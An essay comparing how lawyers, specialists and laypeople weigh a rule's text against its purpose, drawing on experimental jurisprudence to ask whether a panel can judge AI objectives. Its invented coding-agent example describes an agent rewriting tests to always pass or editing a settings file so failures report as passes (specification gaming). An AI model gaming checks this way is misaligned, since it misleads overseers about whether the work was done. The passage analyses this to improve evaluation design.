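# How lawyers, specialists and laypeople weigh text against purpose, and whether a panel can stand in for the designers of an AI objective

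## Text, purpose and the people who judge compliance

A rule's wording seldom matches the reason for the rule in every case that later comes up. Someone judging compliance can therefore look at the rule's *text*, which is the literal meaning of its words, or its *purpose*, which is the rule-maker's reason for adopting it. Legal philosophers have argued since the 1950s over which of the two determines whether a person has broken a rule.

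People who build AI systems face the same question. They steer a system with an *AI objective*, the instruction, reward or test they use to score its work, and the system can satisfy the objective's wording while defeating its purpose. Someone then has to judge whether the system complied. The obvious judges are the objective's *designers*, the people who chose and wrote it, but they are not always available or impartial, so it matters whether others can judge in their place.

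### No vehicles in the park

The standard example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, used it to argue that most words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. The rule plainly forbids cars, but whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes is open to argument. Hart reasoned that without a core, nobody could use general words to tell other people how to behave. In the penumbra, a judge can't reach the answer by deduction, because the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether a toy car is one. The judge therefore has to take responsibility for a decision, and whether that decision is sound depends on some idea of what the law ought to be.

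Lon Fuller (1958) replied to Hart in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, published in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park, and other residents who find the memorial ugly and cite the rule against vehicles. The truck is hard to place in either Hart's core or his penumbra, because in ordinary speech it is as good an example of a vehicle as a car is, but on a pedestal it endangers nobody. Fuller thought that the word "vehicle" alone had never settled even the case of cars. A reader can exclude a car without asking what the rule is for only because every likely purpose, such as quiet or pedestrian safety, gives the same result.

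The truck is a slightly flawed example because, as the legal theorist Frederick Schauer (2008) points out in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, a truck bolted to a base may no longer be a vehicle, in which case the rule's words and purpose never conflicted. Fuller's other example avoids this problem. A statute imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station, and its evident target is people who settle there for the night. Police arrest a passenger who was asleep sitting upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who had brought a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fines the man with the blanket and frees the passenger has been unfaithful to the law, and he clearly expects the answer to be no.

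Hart and Fuller may have disagreed less than the example suggests. Hart later wrote that legal rules are always open to exceptions that nobody can list in advance, so he might well have let the truck in. According to Schauer, Hart also conceded in 1983 that a legal system could fix the core of a rule by its purpose, or by what its makers intended, instead of by its wording. The remaining difference is that Fuller considered reading a rule in light of its purpose part of what makes something law at all, whereas Hart considered it something that legal systems may do, perhaps wisely, but need not.

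Hart and Fuller also disagreed about how judges and lawyers actually apply rules. Fuller believed that they read for purpose. Schauer reads Hart as suspecting that plain words matter more in practice, though he grants that Hart may not have put it that way. The legal scholar Brian Tamanaha (2008), in *Revisting Hart v. Fuller*, saw "a strong consensus on Hart's side", but this was his impression, in a blog post, of what legal theorists think, and a consensus of theorists cannot settle how other people apply rules. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, treat Hart and Fuller as having made rival predictions that experiments can test.

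"Purpose" means something different in Fuller's account of law than it does for an AI objective. Fuller meant the aim that a reasonable person would find in a reasonable law, rather than what its drafters had in mind, and he thought that finding it takes moral judgement. The purpose of an AI objective is a plainer matter of fact, namely the reason its designers had, sensible or not. A group of thoughtful strangers seems well placed to find Fuller's kind of purpose, but may do much worse at finding a particular team's reason if that reason was odd, technical or selfish. Evidence that people read rules for their purpose therefore applies most safely to AI objectives when an outsider would guess the designers' reason.

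### Four kinds of case

A rule's text and purpose can conflict because rules generalise. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, uses the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen. The rule is meant to ensure that only responsible people drive, but some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some adults never will. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when its text covers conduct that doesn't undermine its purpose, and under-inclusive when its text omits conduct that does.

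Here, a *text-only violation* is an act that breaks the words of a rule but not its purpose, like the passenger's nap. A *purpose-only violation* is an act that defeats the purpose but keeps to the words, like settling down with a blanket and staying awake. Struchiner and colleagues added the two situations in which text and purpose agree, and experimenters have since used all four. The table shows Struchiner and colleagues' example of a man who bans shoes from his home to keep the floor clean, next to the park examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025), which takes the park rule to be about safety.

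| What the act violates | No vehicles in the park | No shoes in the house |
|---|---|---|
| Text and purpose | Driving a car through at full speed | Coming in with dirty boots |
| Text only | Putting a working truck on a pedestal as a monument | Trying on a brand-new pair of shoes |
| Purpose only | Walking about swinging a chainsaw | Coming in barefoot after walking in mud |
| Neither | Walking calmly | Coming in with clean bare feet |

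Experimenters call the cases in the top row "core" cases, which is easy to confuse with Hart's use of the word. For Hart, a case is in the core if it falls within the settled meaning of the rule's words, whatever the rule's purpose. Experimenters also require a core case to violate that purpose.

Hart and Fuller can agree about the top and bottom rows. In the middle two, text and purpose conflict and a judge has to choose between them. *Textualism* is the policy of giving priority to the text in those cases, and a textualist may understand the purpose perfectly well. Schauer describes occasional bad results as what we accept to keep every judge, bureaucrat or police officer from rewriting rules to serve what they think, perhaps wrongly, is best. Struchiner and colleagues add that following the words takes less time and effort than working out the best answer each time, and that people who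 disagree about morals can still agree on a wording and plan around it. Some of this applies to AI. A designer may want an agent to leave certain files alone even when the agent's reasoning favours an edit, because that reasoning might be faulty.

The two mismatches also differ in how much authority an official seems to assert by correcting them. Schauer compares relaxing a restaurant's "no dogs" rule to admit a well-behaved guide dog with extending it to keep out bears and pigs. Extending the rule seems to assert more authority, partly because of a traditional presumption that a rule-maker who names some things means to leave the others out. Schauer warns that the comparison rests on a view about whether it is worse for officials to use power wrongly or to wrongly fail to use it. That view may not apply to AI. Stretching a criminal statute beyond its words exposes a person to punishment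 without warning, and an AI system has no obvious claim to the same protection. A lawyer's reluctance to condemn acts that violate only a rule's purpose is proper in court but might be out of place when scoring software.

It also matters what the judge is asked. Struchiner and colleagues note that a person can think someone broke a rule and still think, on moral grounds, that they should not be punished. Similarly, a judge can be asked whether an AI system followed the instruction or whether its solution should get a good score. People who disagree about the score may still agree about whether the system followed the instruction.

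### A coding agent and its tests

An invented example shows the same four possibilities for an AI objective. A company assigns a bug to an AI coding agent, a program that can read and edit software by itself. The software comes with tests, short programs that run parts of it and report a pass or a failure. The designers instruct the agent, "do not change any file in the tests folder". Their purpose is to keep the tests a reliable check on the agent's work. The agent might then do any of the following.

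- (a) It rewrites a test so that the test always passes. This violates both the text and the purpose.
- (b) It corrects a spelling mistake in a comment inside a test file, a note for human readers that has no effect when the test runs. This is a text-only violation.
- (c) It alters a settings file elsewhere so that the system reports failures as passes. This is a purpose-only violation.
- (d) It repairs the bug. This violates neither.

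The altered settings file in (c) is an *exploit*, meaning a solution that satisfies an AI objective as written but not as its designers meant it. *Specification gaming*, by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at the AI company DeepMind, uses its title as the term for such behaviour, which it defines as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The rewritten test in (a) is not an exploit of this instruction, because the agent disobeys it. The rewritten test would have been an exploit if the designers had given no instruction about the folder and had scored the agent only on how many tests passed.

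Whether (c) defeats the instruction's purpose depends on why the designers gave the instruction, which nobody can tell from the instruction or the settings file. Suppose instead that another team is working in the tests folder that week, and the designers only want to avoid clashes with its edits. Then the corrected spelling mistake in (b) defeats the purpose, since even a tiny edit can clash with a colleague's. The altered settings file in (c) no longer does, though the designers would surely object to it on other grounds. The rewritten test in (a) is a violation under either purpose, just as Fuller's noisy car violates the park rule whether the rule is about quiet or safety. So a judge who guesses the wrong purpose can always get (a) right and still get (b) and (c) wrong.

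The designers may never have thought about settings files. Schauer observes that even a rule that seems to fit its justification perfectly can fit badly in circumstances nobody imagined when writing it. In such a case, there is no earlier thought to recover. The designers' first reaction is a poor guide too, because a designer who sees a full column of passes may be delighted with (c) until someone explains it. A better standard is the *designers' considered verdict*, which is what they say about a solution once they know the facts and have reflected. This standard only settles whose objective it was, without assuming that the designers are wise or that their purpose was a good one.

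### Judges other than the designers

Designers can lack the time and candour that a considered verdict takes. There may be only three or four of them, with a great many solutions to read. They may also have a motive to find (c) tolerable if a product launch depends on the agent's score, or to blame the agent if the instruction was badly drafted. And people change jobs while their instructions stay in use, much as statutes outlast the legislators who passed them. These problems are a reason to consider a *panel*, a group of people other than the designers whose combined verdict replaces theirs, but they don't show that a panel would be a good substitute.

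The panel could include legal experts, domain specialists or laypeople. A *legal expert* is anyone with legal training, and so has practice in applying general words to particular facts, though judges, practising lawyers and law students have had very different amounts of it. A *domain specialist* has training in the field that the rule governs, but not necessarily in law. For the tests folder, that would be a software engineer, who already knows what a settings file can do to a test report. A *layperson* has neither kind of training. The argument for asking laypeople about law is that the law is addressed to everyone and has to guide people who will never go to court. For AI objectives, this argument is weaker when the objective is technical and stronger when an ordinary user wrote the instruction in ordinary language.

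These groups may disagree about what the text means before they consider its purpose. Schauer notes that a term such as "replevin" can have a plain meaning among lawyers and hardly any outside the profession, and that everyday words such as "trespass" and "contract" have legal meanings that differ from their ordinary ones. Software also has its own usage. An engineer might treat the settings that govern the tests as part of the tests, and feel that (c) comes close to breaking the words of the instruction, while a layperson might see only a file in another folder.

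Panel members can disagree with the designers because of random errors, which tend to cancel out, or because of a *shared bias*, an error that most members make in the same direction and that averaging does not remove. Suppose that the designers, on reflection, would accept the corrected spelling mistake in (b), and that nine people vote on it. If two of them misread the description and reject the edit, the other seven outvote them, and different members will probably make the mistakes on the next case. But if seven reject the edit because they believe instructions must be followed as written, the majority is wrong. Adding ninety members from the same population would very likely produce the same wrong answer and make it seem more authoritative.

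A shared bias towards the text would make a panel too strict about the harmless edit in (b) and too lenient about the exploit in (c). Measuring agreement among the members would not reveal this bias, since people who share a bias tend to agree. Detecting it requires comparing the panel's answers with the designers' considered verdicts on at least some of the cases.

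## The view that readers agree enough for a panel to stand in

Someone who favours panels can question whether designers should have the last word on what their instructions mean. On this view, words addressed to an audience mean what that audience would reasonably take them to mean. A competent reader therefore needs only the words and their context to interpret them, and if most such readers agree, nobody needs to consult the designers.

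Many American judges treat statutes this way. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, quotes Oliver Wendell Holmes, who in 1899 told courts to ask what a text would mean coming from "a normal speaker of English". The paper also cites Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who describes textualist judges as agents of the people, not of Congress. During argument in *Facebook v. Duguid*, a case about whether a phrase applied to one verb or two, Chief Justice John Roberts said the most useful way to find the ordinary meaning would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Lior Strahilevitz had already proposed settling contract disputes by surveying representative respondents, and had tested the method.

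Part of this argument is about giving fair warning to people who have to obey the law, which matters little for an AI system. Another part is that authors bear some responsibility for what their words convey. This applies to designers who put an instruction into ordinary words, since they know the system may have little else to go on. Suppose the designers of the tests-folder instruction also keep some tests in a folder named "examples", and the agent edits a file there. On reflection, they might judge that the edit defeated their purpose. A panel could still tell them that no competent reader would have thought the instruction covered that folder, in which case they should fix the instruction. That would be useful, but it is a narrower role than judging in the designers' place.

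The argument also leaves open which readers count. Martínez distinguishes judges who ask how an ordinary person would read a text from judges who ask how a skilled, well-informed reader would. Others combine the two and give words their ordinary meaning unless they are terms of art. In a contract, for example, an ordinary reader takes "person" to mean a human being, but courts include corporations, as a lawyer would. Courts often don't make clear which reader they have in mind.

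Researchers have had a similar dispute about whether to survey laypeople or experts. Experimental jurisprudence, which uses the methods of psychology to study legal concepts, has mostly surveyed laypeople, and the legal scholar Kevin Tobia defended that practice in his article *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2022). The case for surveying laypeople is strongest where the law borrows an everyday concept, such as consent or causation, or claims to follow ordinary meaning. Felipe Jiménez and other critics object that lay views should not replace expert ones, because the meaning of legal concepts comes from how judges and lawyers use them. The critics seem right about technical terms like "replevin", and Tobia seems right about everyday words like "vehicle". Designers of AI objectives use both kinds of word, often in one sentence, so the better choice of reader will vary. The choice would matter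 little if laypeople and experts nearly always read a text the same way, which researchers can measure.

### What laypeople do with text and purpose

A panel that judges compliance has to notice when text and purpose conflict. In *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014) tested whether people do this in five small studies with adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks. In the first, 81 people imagined breaking a 55 mph speed limit that existed for safety. Three-quarters of those who imagined driving at 57 mph accepted that this was illegal, but none thought they should get a ticket. Of those who imagined driving at 87 mph, 88% thought they should get one.

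People may forgive small offences, so the second study used photographs of a car parked across the painted line of its space. The rule's stated purpose was to stop cars obstructing each other. One photograph showed the car sticking out towards a wall, where it took up nobody's space, and the other showed it sticking out into the next space. About half of the participants who saw the car by the wall would have ticketed it, and about half said it violated the rule's intention. Of those who saw the car in the next space, 97% would have ticketed it. Evidently, people who are told a rule's purpose can still disagree about which acts defeat it.

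The fourth study compared breaking only a rule's text with breaking only its purpose. A university reserves parking spaces for cars with a disabled driver's licence plate, to give disabled people accessible parking. In one version, a disabled driver uses such a space in a borrowed car that has no such plate. In the other, a driver who is not disabled uses the space in a car that has one. Most participants (83%) called the first act illegal, and 23% called the second illegal. Asked whether the driver should get a ticket, 57% said yes in the first case and 33% in the second. Garcia and colleagues rightly emphasise that a third of participants would punish someone who had followed the rule's wording. Still, more of them would punish the disabled driver, who had used the space for its intended purpose, though a sample of 60 leaves the size of that gap uncertain.

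The other two studies were correlational. Participants who thought an act violated a law's intention also tended to think it deserved punishment, whether the act was speeding, hiding income from the tax authorities, catching too many fish or shooting a confused elderly man at night. This is weaker evidence that people reason from purpose, because wanting to punish an act may lead someone to decide that it violated the law's intention.

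None of these studies included an act that violated neither a rule's text nor its purpose. Struchiner and colleagues tested all four kinds of case on 200 volunteers, most of them Brazilian, who answered in Portuguese. The rules were the no-shoes rule, a version of the park rule, a ban on sleeping in a station and a ban on phones in class. Each volunteer read one case under each rule, knowing the rule's purpose, and said whether the person had broken the rule. The table compares their answers with those from the speeding and parking studies. For the speeding and parking studies, it gives the share who called the act illegal, then the share who thought it deserved a ticket.

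| What the act violates | Four rules: broke the rule | Speeding: illegal / ticket | Parking across a line: illegal / ticket | Disabled parking: illegal / ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and purpose | 93% | 90% / 88% | 93% / 97% | not tested |
| Text only | 62% | 75% / 0% | 87% / 52% | 83% / 57% |
| Purpose only | 22% | not tested | not tested | 23% / 33% |
| Neither | 4% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

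Both text and purpose matter to people, and text matters more when they judge whether someone broke a rule. About half of the volunteers in the four-rule experiment had some legal training, mostly as students, so the experiment didn't test laypeople alone. The trained half gave similar answers (58% for text-only violations and 25% for purpose-only ones), although other comparisons find legal experts more textualist. The park rule was an exception, probably because its text-only case involved a toy car, which most volunteers didn't consider a vehicle.

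A panel's majority vote can fail to reflect purpose even when its members take purpose into account. If every purpose-only violation struck 22% of people as a breach, a panel of nine random people deciding by majority would let such an act through about 97 times in 100. The vote shares are more informative than the verdict, since 22% is well above the 4% for acts that violate nothing. Anyone using a panel to catch exploits would do better to investigate cases where a substantial minority objects than to count majorities.

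How much weight people give the text also depends on the questionnaire. In a further experiment, Struchiner and colleagues asked 364 volunteers about cases that violated either a rule's text or its purpose, but not both. When the questionnaire also asked whether the person was morally to blame, volunteers rated text-only violations as clearer breaches, at 4.6 on a seven-point scale against 3.5 for purpose-only ones. Without that question, they rated both at about 3.5. One explanation is that people who can express blame separately feel freer to judge the rule on its words. Another study used 24 borderline cases and asked each person only one kind of question. In that study, judgements of rule-breaking followed blame about as closely as they followed the text. So the figures in the table don't measure a fixed lay preference for text, and two panels could reach different verdicts because their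 forms used different wording.

Text and stated purpose don't fully explain how people judge rule violations, either. In the first study by Struchiner and colleagues, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant that banned dogs to spare its customers a nuisance. Nine in ten said that a customer with a quiet dog in her purse had broken the rule, but only 48% said the same of a customer with a guide dog. They recognised both animals as dogs and thought them about equally unlikely to bother anyone. Something besides the text and the owner's stated purpose must have led them to judge the two cases differently, perhaps sympathy for a customer who needs a dog.

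### Lawyers and laypeople on 180 real disputes

Those experiments used fairly few cases, all invented. Martínez put 180 real disputes to 4,533 laypeople and 2,373 lawyers. In each dispute, a judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning of a statute, contract, will or similar document, and had preferred one interpretive tool to a rival that pointed the other way. Most of these tools were *canons*, rules of thumb about how people use language. Under one canon, a list excludes whatever it doesn't mention, while under its rival, the items listed may be only examples. In 1950 the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that canons come in such opposing pairs, which would leave judges free to pick whichever suits them. If so, readers should split about evenly over cases like these.

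One question came from a 1938 Virginia case. If a law forbids letting any "horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" run loose on enclosed land, does it also forbid letting a turkey run loose there? The court had decided the law didn't cover dogs or fowl. Participants answered yes or no to eight such questions, gave their confidence in each answer and estimated how many other people would agree. The lawyers were volunteers, but Martínez offered $500 to the one who best predicted other lawyers' answers and $500 to the one who best predicted laypeople's.

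| Result | Laypeople | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share choosing the more popular reading | 74.7% | 77.3% |
| Disputes in which at least two-thirds agreed | 127 of 180 | 132 of 180 |
| Disputes in which the court chose the majority's reading | 139 of 180 | 143 of 180 |
| Average confidence in one's own reading | 86.5% | 89.4% |
| Correct predictions of one's own group's majority, all disputes | 63.4% | 73.0% |
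| The same, only disputes with a clear majority | 66.7% | 77.6% |

Llewellyn's claim, taken strictly, looks wrong for these cases. The more popular of two readings always gets at least half the votes, so the scale in the first row starts at 50%, and averages of 75% and 77% are roughly halfway between an even split and unanimity. That is enough agreement to make many verdicts repeatable. If 75% of a population favours a reading, a majority of nine random members will favour it about 95% of the time, compared with about 73% of the time if only 60% of the population does. Lay agreement fell short of two-thirds in 53 of the 180 disputes, so a small panel would be somewhat erratic in many of them.

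A majority of lawyers and a majority of laypeople chose the same reading in 146 of the 180 disputes (81%). In the other 34, the choice between a panel of lawyers and a lay panel would decide the answer. Age, gender, race and politics made less difference. On each of these, majorities of the subgroups that Martínez compared chose the same reading in more than 90% of disputes. Court rulings don't help to choose between the panels. If neither group ever split evenly, the totals imply that courts sided with the lawyers in 19 of the 34 disputes and with the laypeople in 15.

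Martínez takes the overall match between courts and readers as a sign that judges who claim to follow plain meaning are mostly sincere. The match is also mildly encouraging for panels, because the participants saw only a few lines, while the judges had heard both sides argue. But the match depended on the canon. One canon limits a general word in a list to things like the specific ones beside it. When judges relied on that canon, on average only 39% of laypeople and 45% of lawyers agreed with them.

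Participants were bad at predicting how other people would read a text. Martínez counted a prediction as correct if someone in the majority estimated that more than half of others agreed with them, or if someone in the minority estimated that fewer than half did. Laypeople would have been right about 75% of the time if they had always assumed that most others shared their reading, because about 75% of them were in the majority. They were actually right 63% of the time. Lawyers were better at predicting other lawyers, but they too would have done slightly better by always assuming that most others agreed with them. When lawyers predicted laypeople, they were right in only 56% of trials. An estimate of exactly 50% could never count as correct, which may explain some of the shortfall, and a single prize is a weak incentive when so many people are competing for it. But a lawyer's sense of how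 ordinary people would read a text is still a poor substitute for asking them. A reader's confidence is not a good guide to whether others agree, since people who held the minority reading also tended to be very sure of it.

Language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, predicted laypeople's readings better than lawyers or laypeople did. Martínez gave the same disputes to seven OpenAI models, all released in 2025 or earlier. GPT-4's own reading matched the lay majority's in 140 disputes, and o3's matched the lawyers' majority in 140, so the best models agreed with human readers about as often as the courts did. When asked to predict which reading most laypeople would choose, GPT-4 was right in 74% of trials. The best model at predicting lawyers was right in 70%, slightly less often than lawyers themselves. The models mostly couldn't name the case behind a question, and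 they did about as well when they couldn't, which suggests that they weren't repeating memorized court decisions.

A model could therefore be a cheap way to estimate what a human panel would say, especially since predictions improved when Martínez included examples of how people had answered similar questions. But running one model many times doesn't produce a panel, because the models gave the same yes-or-no answer about 97% of the time on disputes that divided human readers. Models from other companies also gave highly correlated answers, so ten model verdicts may contain little more information than one.

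### Readers who agree and authors who may not

Martínez's participants said what a law's words covered. They weren't told the law's purpose or asked to weigh it against the text, as Struchiner and colleagues' participants were. Some may have considered purpose anyway. A loose turkey can damage a field much as a goat can, so people who said the law covered turkeys may have been reasoning from its apparent purpose, or may just have read the list of animals as examples. It's impossible to tell which from the answers. In any case, a panel could agree perfectly about words and be no help with an exploit. Everyone might accept that the settings file in the coding example is outside the tests folder, but that wouldn't answer the designers' complaint.

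The study also didn't include the people who wrote the texts. Laypeople, lawyers, judges and language models were all reading someone else's words, so none of their answers can serve as the standard for judging the others. Martínez warns that agreement about plain meaning doesn't establish the correct legal outcome. Someone who believes a statute should be read by its public meaning can do without its writers, because on that view the legislature's private intentions don't count. The designers' intentions do count for an AI objective, and the designers may be available to ask.

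For everyday instructions and cases, agreement among readers is plausibly evidence of what an author meant, because people write to be understood and the reading most people reach is usually the one the writer expected. This supports using a panel, but it relies on writers being able to predict their readers, and Martínez's participants predicted other readers poorly in disputed cases. Designers might do better with their own words, or they might do worse because they already know what they mean. Garcia and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may overestimate how obvious a law's purpose is to others, and software teams may well do the same.

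The choice of disputes limits how far the 75% figure applies to AI objectives. Martínez selected cases in which a judge had called the meaning plain, and left out cases that needed very long provisions or a lot of background knowledge, such as complicated tax and bankruptcy cases. Readers would probably agree less about a technical objective and more about routine cases, since people seldom go to court over those.

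AI systems also change the mix of cases. A system that benefits from a high score will tend to find exploits, so a panel is likely to see far more purpose-only violations than people meet in daily life. Most volunteers in the four-rule experiment did not count such violations as breaking the rule.

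## The view that legal training pulls judgement towards the text

A designer who finds lay readers too erratic might turn to lawyers, who learn to separate whether a rule covers an act from whether they like the result. A panel of lawyers should therefore follow an instruction's words more consistently than a lay panel would. If so, it would probably also condemn more harmless acts that break the words and excuse more exploits that comply with them.

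### A drink-driving rule in 15 countries

The broadest evidence that legal experts favour the text comes from Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*. Their studies had 5,794 participants and included a survey experiment in 15 countries. One rule in the studies punished any driver with a trace of alcohol on their breath, and its purpose was to prevent accidents. *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023), an article from Georgetown Law, where Tobia teaches, describes two drivers for whom the rule's text and purpose conflict. One has used a mouthwash that contains alcohol, which is a text-only violation. The other has taken ecstasy, which is a purpose-only violation because it makes him dangerous but leaves no alcohol on his breath.

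Participants of every nationality considered both text and purpose, and generally gave more weight to the text. The size of this difference varied a good deal between countries, because people's moral view of an act influenced their judgement of rule-breaking more in some places than in others. Legal experts were more likely than laypeople to disregard their moral view entirely, and Hannikainen and colleagues think this is why the experts' judgements were more textualist.

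Setting aside her moral views can make a judge more textualist because it removes one reason to depart from the words, even if she understands the rule's purpose as well as anyone. Most people would think that the driver who used mouthwash had done nothing wrong, which is a reason to let him off, and that the driver on ecstasy had endangered others, which is a reason to condemn him. In both cases the moral view supports the same outcome as the rule's purpose, against its text.

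Cases involving AI objectives often raise fewer moral concerns. Few people have strong feelings about a corrected spelling mistake in a comment. If legal experts differ from laypeople mainly because the experts discount their own moral views, the two groups should differ less over that edit than over drivers on drugs. They might still differ over the altered settings file, which looks like cheating. By the same reasoning, nationality should matter less on a panel that scores software than it did in the survey. These are predictions that a survey about rules for human conduct can't confirm.

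Since laypeople favoured the text too, legal expertise seems to strengthen a tendency that most people already have. A designer who replaced a legal panel with a lay one would still have a panel that favoured the text. The difference between lawyers and laypeople also doesn't appear in every sample. In the four-rule experiment by Struchiner and colleagues, volunteers with some legal training answered much like everyone else. When Martínez asked what the words of real legal texts covered, majorities of lawyers and laypeople usually chose the same reading.

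Lawyers might also differ from laypeople in how they interpret the words, not only in how much weight they give them. If a notice says that some seats are reserved, most people infer that others are free, though the words don't say so. Linguists call this pragmatic meaning. In *When Lawyers Are More Logical Than Ordinary Speakers*, Domaneschi, Poggi and Marocchini (2022) asked whether legal experts are more cautious than ordinary speakers about reading such meaning into a text, and answered "both yes and no". So a designer shouldn't assume that lawyers will read every instruction more narrowly than other people do, even if they give its words more weight.

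### Rewarding people for matching a partner

Hannikainen and colleagues also tested one way textualism might arise. In their game, pairs of players judged whether someone had broken a rule. The players could not communicate and had an incentive to give matching answers. The incentive made them keep more closely to the rule's literal meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reward was money and the players were laypeople, so the shift didn't require legal training.

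Hannikainen and colleagues favour an explanation based on *focal points*, an idea that the economist Thomas Schelling developed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two people who have to meet in New York but can't contact each other may both go to Grand Central Station because each expects the other to think of it, even if it isn't the best place to meet. Similarly, two people with different moral views about drugs and driving can both see whether a rule mentions alcohol, so if they want to give the same answer, they are safer relying on the rule's words.

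The percentages from the four-rule experiment show how strong this incentive can be. When asked for their own opinion, 22% of volunteers thought that a purpose-only violation broke the rule. Suppose someone who shares that opinion earns a dollar only if her answer matches that of a randomly chosen volunteer. She would have a 22% chance of earning it if she answered honestly and a 78% chance if she said that nobody broke the rule. For text-only violations, which 62% called a breach, it is more profitable to say that someone broke the rule. So a player who knew these percentages and cared only about the money would give the textualist answer in both cases, whatever she believed. She would have even more reason to do so if she expected her partner to reason the same way.

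This calculation only requires most people to lean towards the text already, whether or not the text has any special status, because a reward for matching amplifies the majority view. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need rules under which most people side with the purpose when they answer alone. A reward for matching would then move people towards the text if the words themselves are the focal point, or further towards the purpose if people are just following the majority.

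A company that pays raters on an AI panel a bonus for agreeing with one another is running a version of this game. Under either explanation, its raters have a reason to call the altered settings file compliant even if they privately think it defeats the instruction, and their agreement would look like evidence that the panel was reliable. Martínez's prizes didn't create this problem, because he rewarded participants for predicting other people's answers and asked for their own readings separately. A company could avoid it by paying raters for matching the designers' considered verdicts on cases where those are known.

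Bystranowski, Hannikainen and Tobia (2025), in *Legal Interpretation as Coordination*, apply the idea to judges. They argue that judges try to interpret rules as their peers, other officials and society at large would, and that all of these people can often converge on the plain meaning, which makes law more uniform and easier to predict. They offer this as a new argument in the old dispute over whether judges should follow the plain meaning even when there are compelling reasons not to.

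The argument is a good one for courts, because people plan their lives around the law and can't do that if each judge reads it differently. It is weaker for a panel that judges an AI system's work, where matching the designers' judgement matters more than predictability. Predictable scoring still has some value, because designers can't improve an objective if they don't know how the panel will apply it. But a system trained to get high scores might benefit from a predictable panel if that panel is consistently lenient about exploits.

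### Training, selection and habit

Legal expertise wasn't randomly assigned in the survey, so the difference between people with and without it could have several causes. Law school might teach people to follow the words of a rule and set aside their moral view of the case. People who already think that way might be more likely to study law or stay in the profession. Lawyers might also have learned from years of working with courts that other lawyers are most likely to accept an argument from the text. The game shows that a need to agree can push people towards the text without any training, but it doesn't show that this happened to the lawyers.

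A fourth possibility is that lawyers think about the questions more analytically. Struchiner and colleagues found that encouraging analytic thinking made people adhere more closely to the text, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research in which a rule's purpose had more influence on people under time pressure. If lawyers treat a short case description as a professional exercise while laypeople answer with their first reaction, differences in effort might explain some of the gap.

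To separate training from selection, researchers could test people before they start law school and again after several years of practice, along with similar people who applied to law school but took another path. If selection explains the gap, future lawyers should already favour the text more than other people do before they start. If training explains it, that preference should develop later, and only in those who studied law. The researchers would have to track people who left the profession, since the gap could also widen because less textualist lawyers quit.

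Researchers would need a different experiment to test whether lawyers are responding to a need to agree. They could give practising lawyers the same cases, telling a random half that other lawyers will compare these rulings with their own, and the rest that nobody will rely on their answers. If the second group were less textualist, that would suggest the need to agree is at least part of the cause. If both groups gave the same answers, the result would be harder to interpret, because lawyers may keep favouring the text out of habit even when they don't need to agree. Researchers could test the effort explanation more easily, by giving laypeople as much time and reason to think as the lawyers have.

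A designer's options depend on why lawyers are textualist. If it is because they expect to have to agree with other lawyers, telling each panel member that nobody will compare their answers may be enough to make them less so. If the cause is selection into the profession or years of training, a short instruction is less likely to change much, and a designer who wants legal skill will probably have to accept the textualism too.

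### What moves judges

Lawyers' reputation for following the text comes partly from their own accounts of themselves, which experiments with judges give some reason to doubt. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case. They varied the defendant's legally irrelevant personal characteristics and whether a weak precedent, meaning an earlier decision that a court may take into account, favoured the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more, but it had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, while the defendant's characteristics had a large one. When the judges explained their decisions, they wrote about precedent and policy and never mentioned those characteristics.

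A sample of 32 is small, but a larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2021) gave a similar case to 299 judges from seven countries. The effect of precedent was barely detectable, and they estimated it to be smaller than the effect of the irrelevant characteristics.

Sympathy can also influence how judges apply the words of a statute. In *Heart versus Head* (2015), Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie gave American judges invented cases to decide. In one, a man had pasted a false visa into his genuine passport, and judges had to decide whether he had forged an identity document. They were more likely to say yes if he was entering the country to hunt someone down for a drug cartel than if he was a father trying to pay for his sick child's treatment, though his reason for coming had no bearing on whether the document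 was a forgery. In another case, judges were more willing to cancel credit-card debt from caring for a sick relative than debt from a spring-break trip. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (2019), Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li found a similar effect in a case about a landlord who was late in handing over a property. Judges awarded the tenant more compensation when they had read that the landlord had poor moral character.

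Judges' general principles don't always predict their rulings. A judge might agree that officials should apply a clear rule even when the result is harsh, and then make an exception for a particular person. Piotr Bystranowski and colleagues (2022), in *Do Formalist Judges Abide By Their Abstract Principles?*, compared answers to abstract questions with answers to concrete cases in Poland and Brazil. They expected less inconsistency in Poland, where the legal culture puts more emphasis on following rules strictly, but found no significant difference between the countries, even among professional legal decision-makers.

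Legal professionals seem to follow their stated judicial philosophy more consistently than the public does. PsyPost's *Most Americans don't actually understand the judicial philosophies they endorse* describes a study in which legal professionals chose case outcomes that matched their philosophy 54% of the time, compared with 38% for the public. Recruiting lawyers who call themselves textualists would therefore produce verdicts that fit the label only somewhat more often than laypeople's would.

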